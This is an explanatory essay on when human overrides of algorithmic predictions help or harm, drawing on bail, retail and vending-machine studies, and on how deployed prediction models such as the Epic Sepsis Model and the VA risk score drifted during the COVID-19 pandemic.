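If people make 200 mistakes without a score and 170 when they can see and override it, while the score alone makes 150, then giving people the score prevents 30 mistakes and letting them override it causes 20. A trial of access would show a benefit, a study of overrides would show that discretion does harm, and both results would be correct. If the score alone made 190 mistakes, the trial of access would have the same result, but overrides would prevent 20 mistakes.

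*Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, recommends also assigning advisers to students at random, to help separate the effect of an adviser's discretion from the effect of the tool. Courts already assign cases to judges almost at random, and economists have used this to study overrides in bail decisions.

### Bail judges and the outcomes nobody sees

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases handled by 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime before the case ended, and recommended release or detention. The law required judges to consider only that risk. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

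Judges sometimes override the algorithm only because they want to detain more people than its designers chose to, even if they agree with its ranking of who is riskiest. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

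The judge will have detained some of that 80%, and nobody knows what those defendants would have done if released. Because of this selective-outcome problem, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0%, if all the detained defendants would have offended, to 98%, if all would have behaved well.

The court's rota determines which judge hears a case, so within a given shift and period, judges see similar defendants. Some judges release more of them than others, and researchers can use this variation to estimate the missing outcomes.

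In an invented example, 80% of defendants have scores at or below a cutoff. Strict judges release 85% of this group, and 11% of those released commit misconduct. Lenient judges release 95% of the group, and 13% of those released commit misconduct. A straight line through these two points reaches 14% at a release rate of 100%, so an algorithm that released the whole group would have a misconduct rate of about 14%. That rate can be compared with the misconduct rate of a judge who releases 80% of all defendants.

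Angelova and colleagues fitted such a line through all 62 judges and repeated this at many cutoffs to estimate the algorithm's performance at every release rate the judges used. The method depends on extending the line correctly, but many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the line often needed only a short extension. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and made both worst-case and best-case assumptions about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

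Their main estimate is that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, with a standard error of six percentage points. Misconduct among released defendants was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. About 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing defendants at random, although this estimate is much less precise. These are shares of judges, not overrides, so a judge in the 90% may have made many good overrides.

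The researchers also estimate that releasing everybody would have produced a misconduct rate of 14.7%, compared with 15.9% among the defendants actually released. Total misconduct would still have been higher, at nearly 15 cases per 100 defendants instead of about 13, because judges released only 83% of defendants.

The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violent crimes, and when they weighted each type of outcome by its harm to society. This makes it less likely that the judges did worse only because they cared about something the measure leaves out. Most judges also did worse than the algorithm within every group of defendants the researchers examined by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, which makes it less likely that the judges' results reflect goals the law does not allow.

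All the judges had the algorithm's recommendation, so the study cannot show whether it helped them. Judges working without it might have done even worse. The judges did respond to the recommendation, as release rates dropped by nearly 14 percentage points where it switched from release to detention.

### What the better judges did differently

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. This seems to be more than luck, because judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half fairly well.

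Angelova's team compared judges who were likely to do worse than the algorithm with judges who had a better chance of beating it. The better judges did not override the algorithm less often or have more experience, and both groups treated the information it used in much the same way. Former police officers were less likely to be in the better group, but no other background characteristic the team tested made a clear difference.

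The groups did differ in how they used private information. Each judge received a report with facts the algorithm did not use, such as the defendant's address and a court officer's warnings about danger to others. The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They paid less attention to the officer's warnings, which were more informative.

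The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After a hearing for a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, their release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. The better judges showed no such change. This resembles Meehl's problem of too many exceptions, but here the supposed reason for an exception was a different person's crime.

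Weaker judges also set cash bail about ten percentage points more often, even though neither the algorithm nor the report included information about what a defendant could afford. Better judges more often ordered supervision or drug and alcohol treatment. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, addiction and finances, while weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

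Angelova and colleagues suggest that judges could improve if someone taught them which of these facts matter, for example by having them consider a defendant's finances before setting cash bail. This is a reasonable idea, but no one in the study received such training, and the better judges may have had abilities that others could not learn from a list of relevant facts. Judges also have trouble learning from ordinary experience because, like the doctor who sees results only for the patients she biopsies, they never find out how the people they detained would have behaved.

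Public scrutiny does not seem to substitute for teaching. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), the same researchers found that judges facing re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their earlier behavior.

The Colorado teams' discretion seems to have been more useful than the judges'. One likely reason is that the bail algorithm predicted almost exactly the outcome judges were legally required to minimise, while the Colorado score predicted removal from home, which is only loosely related to whether a visit would help. The teams had also just heard an allegation that the score did not take into account. Judges usually decided from the written report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so they had less information to add, and most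 of them made the decisions noisier.

### Overrides in shops and vending machines

A retailer can avoid the selective-outcome problem by recording what its staff want to do and then ignoring their choices in some places. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) did this with an American car-parts chain in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*. The chain's software recommended removing slow-selling products from the shelves, and its merchants rejected more than half of those recommendations.

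George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes the 12-month experiment, which covered more than 30,000 products. Some stores kept the products that merchants wanted to keep, while a random selection of other stores followed the software. The stores that followed the merchants' overrides were 5.77% less profitable.

For new products, however, the overrides raised profits by more than 23%. The loss came from established and declining products, which made up most of the stock. New parts have no sales history for software to learn from, but merchants can ask suppliers, who know how many of the parts car dealers are already buying. A company with these results could allow overrides for new products and follow the software for old ones.

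Merchants can also contribute their knowledge before the software makes its recommendation. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a later experiment at a spare-parts chain, where merchants could adjust the sales forecast that an inventory algorithm used. Profits were 4.92% higher than with full automation. The merchants' role was like that of the demand planner who adds 60 units for a promotion and leaves the rest to the model. The two experiments involved different decisions, so they do not prove that adjusting an input is always better than overriding an output.

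Another option is to limit overrides. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, tested this with 553 workers at a large Chinese vending-machine company, where an algorithm decided how much of each product to stock. One group could not override the algorithm, another could override it freely, and a third could make at most two downward changes per machine each time.

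| Overrides allowed | Inventory | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 1.95% lower | 1.19% lower |
| At most two reductions per machine | 1.28% lower | No harm found |

With the limit, the company kept about two-thirds of the inventory savings without losing sales. Workers who could make only two reductions made better choices about where to use them. The benefits were largest for experienced workers and for products whose sales were still growing, which fits the results for new car parts.

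The clinician with ten real broken-leg cases and 90 false exceptions shows why limiting overrides might work. Her overrides reduced the number of correct predictions from the formula's 891 to 829. If she could override only 20 times and picked those cases at random from her 100 exceptions, she would get about 879 right, which is better than 829 but still worse than the formula alone. If she started with the most convincing cases and so included all ten broken legs, she would get 893 right and beat the formula. A limit is therefore most useful for people who can rank their own doubts, even if they have too many. It could be dangerous if a failed laboratory feed gave the model wrong values for 50 patients at once, because the clinician could override only 20 of those predictions.

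### Training and sudden change

These experiments varied who saw a score or who could override it, but not what users had been taught. Before the trial, all the Colorado workers had practised with examples, including a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which state law required them to investigate, and a child with a long history whose new allegation did not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect. These examples taught them when to depart from the score in either direction, which may be part of why the score helped. But the same workers handled both groups of families, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the training from that of the score. Training only half of the teams would have made that comparison possible.

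The teams also showed little sign of getting better at using the score with practice. The reduction in harm was about the same for children reported early in the trial as for those reported some months later, though the estimates are too rough to rule out learning.

How researchers introduce a tool can also affect a study's result. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) argues that the design of an experiment can affect how readily a judge follows a score. A judge who sees scores for only some defendants might pay more attention to those scores than a judge who sees scores all day. *Discretion in the Loop* adds that people may rely on a tool differently if its false alarms become more common after a trial ends.

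Conditions were also fairly stable in most of these studies. The bail data stop in March 2020, when the pandemic ended the in-person interviews that the algorithm needed and the city suspended it. The finding that 90% of judges did worse therefore applies to an algorithm the city had recently updated for its own defendants. Colorado's trial took place during the pandemic, but after reports had recovered to at least 80% of their usual number. The model was trained on data from 2010 to 2014 and its scores still predicted harm to children, so changes since then had not made it useless.

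The merchants' judgement was more useful than the software's for new products, which come closest to unfamiliar cases. The merchants knew which products were new and had suppliers to ask, advantages that people often lack in a sudden shift.

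## What happened to deployed models in the COVID-19 pandemic

In early 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic changed who was in hospital and what people bought within a few weeks, while models fitted to earlier data kept making predictions. The best-known case is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the American health-records company Epic Systems. It warns hospital staff about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. According to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, the model scores patients from 0 to 100, the percentage chance that they will develop sepsis in the next six hours. The university's hospital set the alert to go off at a score of 6.

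Before 2020, a fever in a hospital patient was a fairly useful sign of bacterial infection. COVID-19 causes fever without any bacteria. Suppose that 30 of every 100 patients with a certain temperature, pulse and breathing rate used to have bacterial sepsis. Then 200 COVID-19 patients arrive with the same readings, and only 10 of them also have bacterial sepsis. The true share is now 40 in 300, or 13%, but a model fitted to the earlier patients still outputs 30%, and it does so for three times as many people. This combines concept shift with a change in the mix of inputs. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* gives the same explanation for the failure at Michigan.

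The hospital's nurses complained about the number of alerts. Karandeep Singh, who headed the committee overseeing the hospital's clinical AI, said the number "felt untenable". The hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

### What the alert counts show

Wong, Cao, Singh and colleagues (2021) then checked whether the nurses' experience was typical. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, they aligned data from 24 hospitals in four health systems by the week of each hospital's first COVID-19 case, and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

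| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to three weeks after it, the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Daily alerts rose by 43% even though the number of patients fell by 35%. The share generally rose at larger hospitals, but the change varied among smaller ones.

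The share rose partly because there were fewer patients. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and patients admitted for procedures such as hip replacements seldom look septic. In the first week after the first case, patient numbers fell while the number of alerts stayed about the same, which fits this explanation. But the cancellations can account for less than half of the increase. Even if the missing patients had never set off an alert and nothing else had changed, the remaining 6,634 would have produced the same 953 alerts a day, a share of 14%. The other 410 daily alerts must have come from patients who were sicker than usual, or whom the model rated as sicker.

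Those alerts may have been correct. More than a quarter of hospital patients with COVID-19 in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died, and viruses can cause sepsis too. Wong and colleagues state that they did not evaluate the model's accuracy, so their figures show that the alerts made more work for nurses but not whether the model had become worse at finding sepsis. The earlier letter, which Singh also co-wrote, calls the alerts "spurious" but gives no count of false ones.

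Even correct sepsis alerts could have been a nuisance, because hospitals had designed their response around bacterial infections, and antibiotics do nothing against a virus. The pause could therefore be justified without showing that the model had become less accurate.

The nurses noticed the change from the number of alerts alone. They did not need to know the model's inputs or judge whether any one prediction was right. If a shift had left the number of alerts unchanged, they would not have had this sign of it.

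### The sepsis model before and after the pause

Epic's sepsis prediction model was already unreliable before the pandemic. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes a test of the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. The test measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops the condition than to a random patient who does not. Random guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan test found 0.63. The model flagged nearly one patient in five at some point during their stay, and only 12% of those flagged had sepsis, so staff had to check about eight flagged patients to find one case.

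The two results differ mainly because Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. Epic identified cases from billing records and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well by that standard by detecting cases that clinicians have already noticed. The Michigan team used a stricter definition and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. In tests at other hospitals, the AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Pausing such a weak model probably delayed few diagnoses, although none of these papers includes a count.

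The letter says the hospital decommissioned the model, but the alerts later returned. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Michigan and three other health systems used the original version until they installed its successor. Michigan's data on the successor begin in November 2024.

Epic released this second version in November 2022, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Each hospital fits the second version to its own past patients, whereas the first used the same input weights everywhere. The 2026 validation ran both versions on the same 227,091 hospital visits, with a threshold at each site that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

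| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC at the four health systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

Version 2 did better at every site, though Michigan had the lowest AUC and the lowest share of correct alerts (13%). The score at which the model caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a nurse who moved between the two would have to relearn what a score of 20 means.

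More than 100 health-care organisations still used version 1 in August 2025. The validation does not show how version 2 would perform in another epidemic.

### A score that always flags one patient in ten

The US Veterans Health Administration's Care Assessment Needs score cannot produce a surge of alerts. It helps staff find patients who may need extra support by estimating the chance that a veteran will go into hospital or die within 90 days. The software converts these estimates into ranks from 0 to 99. Several offices treat a rank of 90 or more as high risk, so they flag a tenth of all patients no matter how healthy veterans are that year.

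Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, recalculated the scores of more than five million veterans for each December from 2016 to 2020, then checked who had been hospitalized or died by the following March. Precision, the share of flagged patients who had either outcome, did not change significantly between the 2016 and 2018 scores, but fell from 18.3% to 14.3% between 2016 and 2020.

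The paper's counts show why. All figures below except precision are shares of all veterans. Precision is the second column divided by the fourth, and is within a tenth of a point of the published values.

| December score | Flagged, had the outcome | Flagged, did not | All flagged | All with the outcome | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1.82% | 8.17% | 9.99% | 3.76% | 18.2% |
| 2018 | 1.84% | 8.15% | 9.99% | 3.89% | 18.4% |
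| 2019 | 1.57% | 8.42% | 9.99% | 3.13% | 15.7% |
| 2020 | 1.42% | 8.57% | 9.99% | 2.97% | 14.2% |

Precision depends on three quantities:

precision = (share with the outcome × share of those cases caught) / share flagged

In 2016 the score caught 48.4% of cases (1.82 of every 3.76). If it had caught the same share when the outcome was as rare as it was for the 2020 scores, precision would have been 2.97% × 0.484 / 9.99%, or 14.4%. The rarer outcome alone therefore accounts for about 3.8 of the 4.0 percentage points by which precision fell. The score still caught 47.8% of cases, so its ability to pick out the right veterans hardly changed.

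Kolla and colleagues also point to changes in the inputs, such as more telephone appointments and fewer admissions. Nineteen inputs shifted markedly, but precision and the other measures drifted just as much when the team refitted the model without them. One would expect this if the rarer outcome was responsible.

It is less clear how much of this the pandemic caused. About two-thirds of the fall in precision came between the 2018 and 2019 scores, which neither of the paper's two shorter comparison periods covers. The 90 days of outcomes for the December 2019 scores ended in March 2020, so most of them had passed before American lockdowns began. Veterans avoiding hospitals could explain the later part of the fall, but something else must have caused much of the earlier part.

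The paper reports 18,288 additional false positives over the whole period. A fixed quota makes this almost unavoidable, because when fewer veterans are going to be hospitalized, the software fills more of the quota with people who won't be.

The underlying probabilities became less accurate. The model's average estimate was 3.7% for both the 2016 and the 2020 scores, but the outcome happened to 3.8% of veterans in the first group and 3.0% in the second. A doctor who saw only the rank could not have noticed this change, because a rank of 95 looked the same in both years. Teaching doctors that the score is a rank and not a probability would at least stop them from reading it as a fixed level of risk.

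The change also affected a measure of care quality. Some of the administration's offices track the share of high-risk veterans who see a palliative care team. This share was 2.9% for the 2018 scores and 2.8% for the 2020 scores, so a manager would have noticed little change. But among those who saw the team, the share who neither died nor went into hospital within 90 days rose from 61% to 69%. Some of these veterans may well have benefited from the visit anyway.

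### Eight models under the same shift

The Veterans score kept its ability to rank patients, but other models became nearly useless. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, shows how much the damage can vary within a single set of business records. Lee trained models on orders placed before February 2020 for eight tasks, each filling in one detail of a customer's order, such as its payment terms. Lee then used conformal prediction to make each model output a list of options that should contain the right answer 90% of the time. Lee set the length of the lists using orders from February to July 2020 and tested them on later orders.

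| Detail to predict | Options | Lists containing the answer, Feb–July 2020 | Same, after July 2020 | Loss in points | Weight of the top input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% | 77.1 | 54% |
| Shipping conditions | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% | 71.6 | 51% |
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% | 71.2 | 47% |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% | 18.5 | 49% |
| Delivery terms (item) | 13 | 95.0% | 83.7% | 11.3 | 29% |
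| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% | 10.6 | 24% |
| Delivery terms (order) | 13 | 95.5% | 87.0% | 8.5 | 24% |
| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1 | 43% |

Each figure is an average over 50 models that differ only in their random starting point. For shipping points the average is misleading, because a few of the models got much worse while most did not.

Three standard shift detectors correctly flagged a change in the data on all eight tasks, but the strength of their readings had almost no relation to how much performance the models lost. A company that retired every flagged model would have discarded the one for sales offices, which still worked perfectly.

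In the three severe cases, relying on the model's confidence was worse than ignoring it, because confidence rose as the model's lists stopped containing the right answer. Confidence fell in most of the models that held up better. Anyone who had learned to check predictions only when confidence was low would have checked the wrong orders.

Two of the three worst models, those for shipping conditions and sales groups, relied mainly on the sales document number. Only 2% of those numbers appeared both in the training data and in the later orders. An engineer could have found this design fault before the pandemic by checking which inputs the models used most. But the fault can't be the whole explanation, because when Lee fitted models to 2018 orders and tested them on the second half of 2019, the losses were at most two points, and those orders presumably had new document numbers too. The 2018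 models had a shorter training period, so the comparison is not exact.

Lee proposes using the share of a model's total reliance that is on its top input as a warning sign, which can be calculated without later data. Of the five models above 40%, four lost more than 15 points and one lost nothing. But Lee chose the 40% threshold after looking at these eight tasks. On eight datasets from other fields, the threshold flagged one of the two failures and gave no false alarms.

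Retraining the three worst models every quarter helped unevenly. It added 18.9 points of coverage for shipping conditions, 15.5 for payment terms and about two for sales groups, against average losses of more than 70 points. After correcting for the three tests, even the largest gain could be due to chance. Another method, which lengthens the lists whenever too many of them leave out the correct answer, recovered most of the lost coverage. But the lists for sales groups then held between 74% and 89% of the 459 options, and even 74% is about 340 sales groups, too many to be much use to a clerk.

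Lee built these models for research, and no company is known to have run them during the pandemic. The results show how differently models can fail under the same shift, but not how often deployed models failed.

### Two hospital studies with different answers

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tested whether software can detect harmful changes in the data without waiting for outcomes and then repair the model. They used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals and a model, trained on patients admitted up to 2018, that predicted death in hospital within two weeks. They then replayed March 2019 to August 2020 day by day, as if the model were in use. A detector compared the model's recent outputs with earlier ones.

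The detector found no shift over the pandemic as a whole. Using 14-day windows, it found one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown.

The detector also picked up more ordinary changes. At one hospital, doctors changed how often they ordered two blood tests, and the model became worse for several groups of patients. Its AUC fell by 0.12 for those with respiratory disease. The detector did not detect a shift when two hospitals upgraded to a more sensitive troponin test, although the clinicians' checklist lists that upgrade as an example of a change to report.

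Updating the model whenever the detector raised an alarm worked better than updating it on a fixed schedule or leaving it alone. The best version allowed an update every 120 days and used the previous 60 days of data, which left time for outcomes to become known. Longer training periods made the model lose older patterns it had learned.

The paper reports that updating improved the AUC by 0.44 during the pandemic, which is hard to believe. Since the maximum AUC is 1, the model without updates would have needed an AUC of 0.56 or less, barely better than guessing, but its AUC was mostly around 0.8 in the paper's tests by type of disease. It is plausible that updating helped, but the figure may be a misprint or refer to something else. The team also seems to have chosen its settings on the same 18 months it used to measure the benefit, which would make the method look better than it is.

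Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, found much less deterioration. They fitted separate models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals and tested them on patients up to 2021. No model's AUC changed significantly from year to year. The predicted probabilities for sepsis and delirium drifted somewhat, but they found no significant loss of practical value and no surge of alerts during the pandemic.

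At the community hospital, though, the share of patients with a sepsis alert rose steadily from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, while sepsis was equally common in both years. This 45% increase was about as large as the rise in alerts at the American hospitals, but it took three years and began before the pandemic. The team thinks the model produced more alerts because staff were recording more observations per patient. At the other hospital, a heart and diabetes centre, sepsis alerts stayed level.

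The study could find more alerts but no loss of value because of how it measured value. Its measure, net benefit, subtracts false alerts from true ones after giving the false ones a smaller weight:

net benefit = (true alerts − false alerts × p / (1 − p)) / number of patients

Here p is the risk at which the software sends an alert. The community hospital's threshold for sepsis was 2.67%, so each false alert counts for only 1/36 of a true one. From 2018 to 2021, alerts rose by about 53 per 1,000 patients. If all of these were false, they would cancel out only about one and a half true alerts, which a statistical test could easily miss. This weight makes sense if a nurse can check a false alert at a glance, but less so on a ward where the nurses have stopped reading the alerts.

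The German analysis also compared whole years, while the surge in the American hospitals built up within a month, so an average for 2020 could hide poor performance in April. The team worked from old records, and most of its members were employees of Dedalus, a company that sells software to hospitals. Still, the study usefully balances the Michigan case because it suggests that some models performed well enough during the pandemic to remain in use.

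### Forecasts of growth and electricity

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York suspended its Staff Nowcast in September 2021, a year and a half into the pandemic. The bank had published this weekly estimate of current economic growth since April 2016, using a model that updated the estimate as new economic figures came out.

Almuzara, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0*, explain that unprecedented swings in many of the inputs had made the model hard to estimate. Even after such an event ends, a few months of extreme figures in the training data can distort what a model learns about ordinary months. The bank's economists rebuilt the model to cope better with volatile data, and the New York Fed (2023) announced its return on 8 September of that year. The bank was still publishing it in August 2026, as the New York Fed's *Applied Macroeconomics & Econometrics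 Center (AMEC)* page shows. A two-year break was tolerable for a published growth estimate, but a shop that orders stock every week could not wait that long.

Electricity forecasters cannot stop either, because suppliers have to match demand at every moment. French forecasters had one advantage in March 2020, which was that Italy had locked down a week earlier. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (2020) describes how to use that week. The method first measures how the coefficients of a demand model change when one refits it to Italian data from the start of the crisis. It then adds the same changes to the French model, scaled for the size of the country:

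new French coefficients = old French coefficients + ρ × change in the Italian coefficients

The scale factor ρ is France's yearly electricity consumption divided by Italy's. If France uses one and a half times as much electricity and the lockdown lowers Italian demand at eight in the morning by 4 gigawatts, the French forecast for that hour falls by 6 gigawatts. The method assumes that the French will respond as the Italians did, but it can reduce errors from the first day of the French lockdown, before any data from it exist. *Hierarchical transfer learning with applications for electricity load forecasting* (2021) instead keeps the old French model and trains a second model on the few lockdown data available to correct the first model's errors.

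The Italian figures played the same part as the demand planner's 60 units for the promotion.

The evidence from lending is thinner. The Bank of England surveyed 32 British banks in August 2020, and more than a third said the pandemic had made their machine-learning models perform worse, according to Central Banking's *Covid-19 highlighted machine learning model limits*. The banks were assessing their own models early in the pandemic, when many of their newest loans could not yet have gone bad. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* concludes that banks need to monitor their models more continuously instead of relying on one-off tests.

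### Pausing, recalibrating, retraining and human review

These organisations responded in different ways, and the responses suit different problems.

| Response | Needs outcomes from after the change? | Can it change who ranks highest? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the model | No | No ranking while it is off | Correct alerts stop too |
| Raise the alert threshold | No | No | Misses milder cases |
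| Recalibrate the probabilities | Usually | No | Wrong again if conditions return to normal |
| Retrain the model | Yes, many | Yes | May forget older patterns |
| Have people review each prediction | No | Yes, case by case | Takes time when staff have least of it |

Pausing a model is the quickest option and doesn't require anyone to know what went wrong. The better the model was, the more is lost by pausing it. Michigan gave up a tool whose alerts had been right about one time in eight. Pausing a model whose alerts were right half the time would be a more serious loss, and would require some evidence that its accuracy had fallen.

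Raising the alert threshold is a milder version of the same thing. To get from 1,363 alerts a day back to 953, the 24 hospitals would have had to drop the 30% of alerts with the lowest scores. That would have returned the nurses' workload to its earlier level, but it might have removed alerts for patients in the early stages of bacterial sepsis, while very sick COVID-19 patients continued to trigger them.

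Recalibration corrects the probabilities and leaves the order of patients alone. If the outcome has become rarer and nothing else has changed, the correction is simple:

new odds = old odds × (odds of the outcome now / odds of the outcome before)

For the Veterans score, the outcome rate fell from 3.76% to 2.97%, so the odds are multiplied by about 0.78. A veteran with an estimated risk of 20% has odds of 0.25, which become 0.196, or a risk of 16%. This correction would help a doctor who sees probabilities. It would not reverse the fall in precision, as Kolla's team points out, because the same tenth of veterans would still rank highest. To restore precision, the administration would have to flag fewer people.

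Recalibration suits models that still rank people well by risk, as many seem to. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) cites a study that followed seven models of acute kidney injury for nine years. The models continued to rank patients well, but their predicted probabilities became less accurate. Recalibration cannot, however, separate a patient with COVID-19 from one with bacterial sepsis if the model receives the same inputs for both.

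Retraining can separate them if the hospital adds an input that distinguishes them, such as a COVID-19 test result, but it takes the longest. The best version of the Toronto method needed 60 days of data, while the surge in sepsis alerts was well under way within three weeks of a hospital's first case. Guan and colleagues also warn that a model updated on recent patients can lose what it learned about rarer diseases. Kolla's team recommends recalibration for small, frequent shifts and retraining for large ones that last. This is sensible advice, but in April 2020 nobody knew how long the shift would last.

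People can tell some of these patients apart immediately. A nurse who knows that her patient has tested positive for COVID-19 has a fact that a model fitted before 2018 could not have learned to use, much like the Allegheny County call workers who could open a family's records. But the average hospital in the study went from about 40 sepsis alerts a day to 63 while its patients were unusually ill, and staff may not have had time to review each alert properly.

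That is a good reason for staff to report a problem with the whole model instead of overriding it patient by patient. One decision by the Michigan committee replaced thousands of separate ones. Kolla and colleagues recommend warning users in real time when a model's performance slips, and teaching health workers about drift so that they do not rely too much on the model. None of the pandemic studies compared staff who had such warnings or lessons with staff who did not. The published accounts of the Michigan pause mention no special teaching, only nurses with too many alerts and a committee with the power to switch them off.
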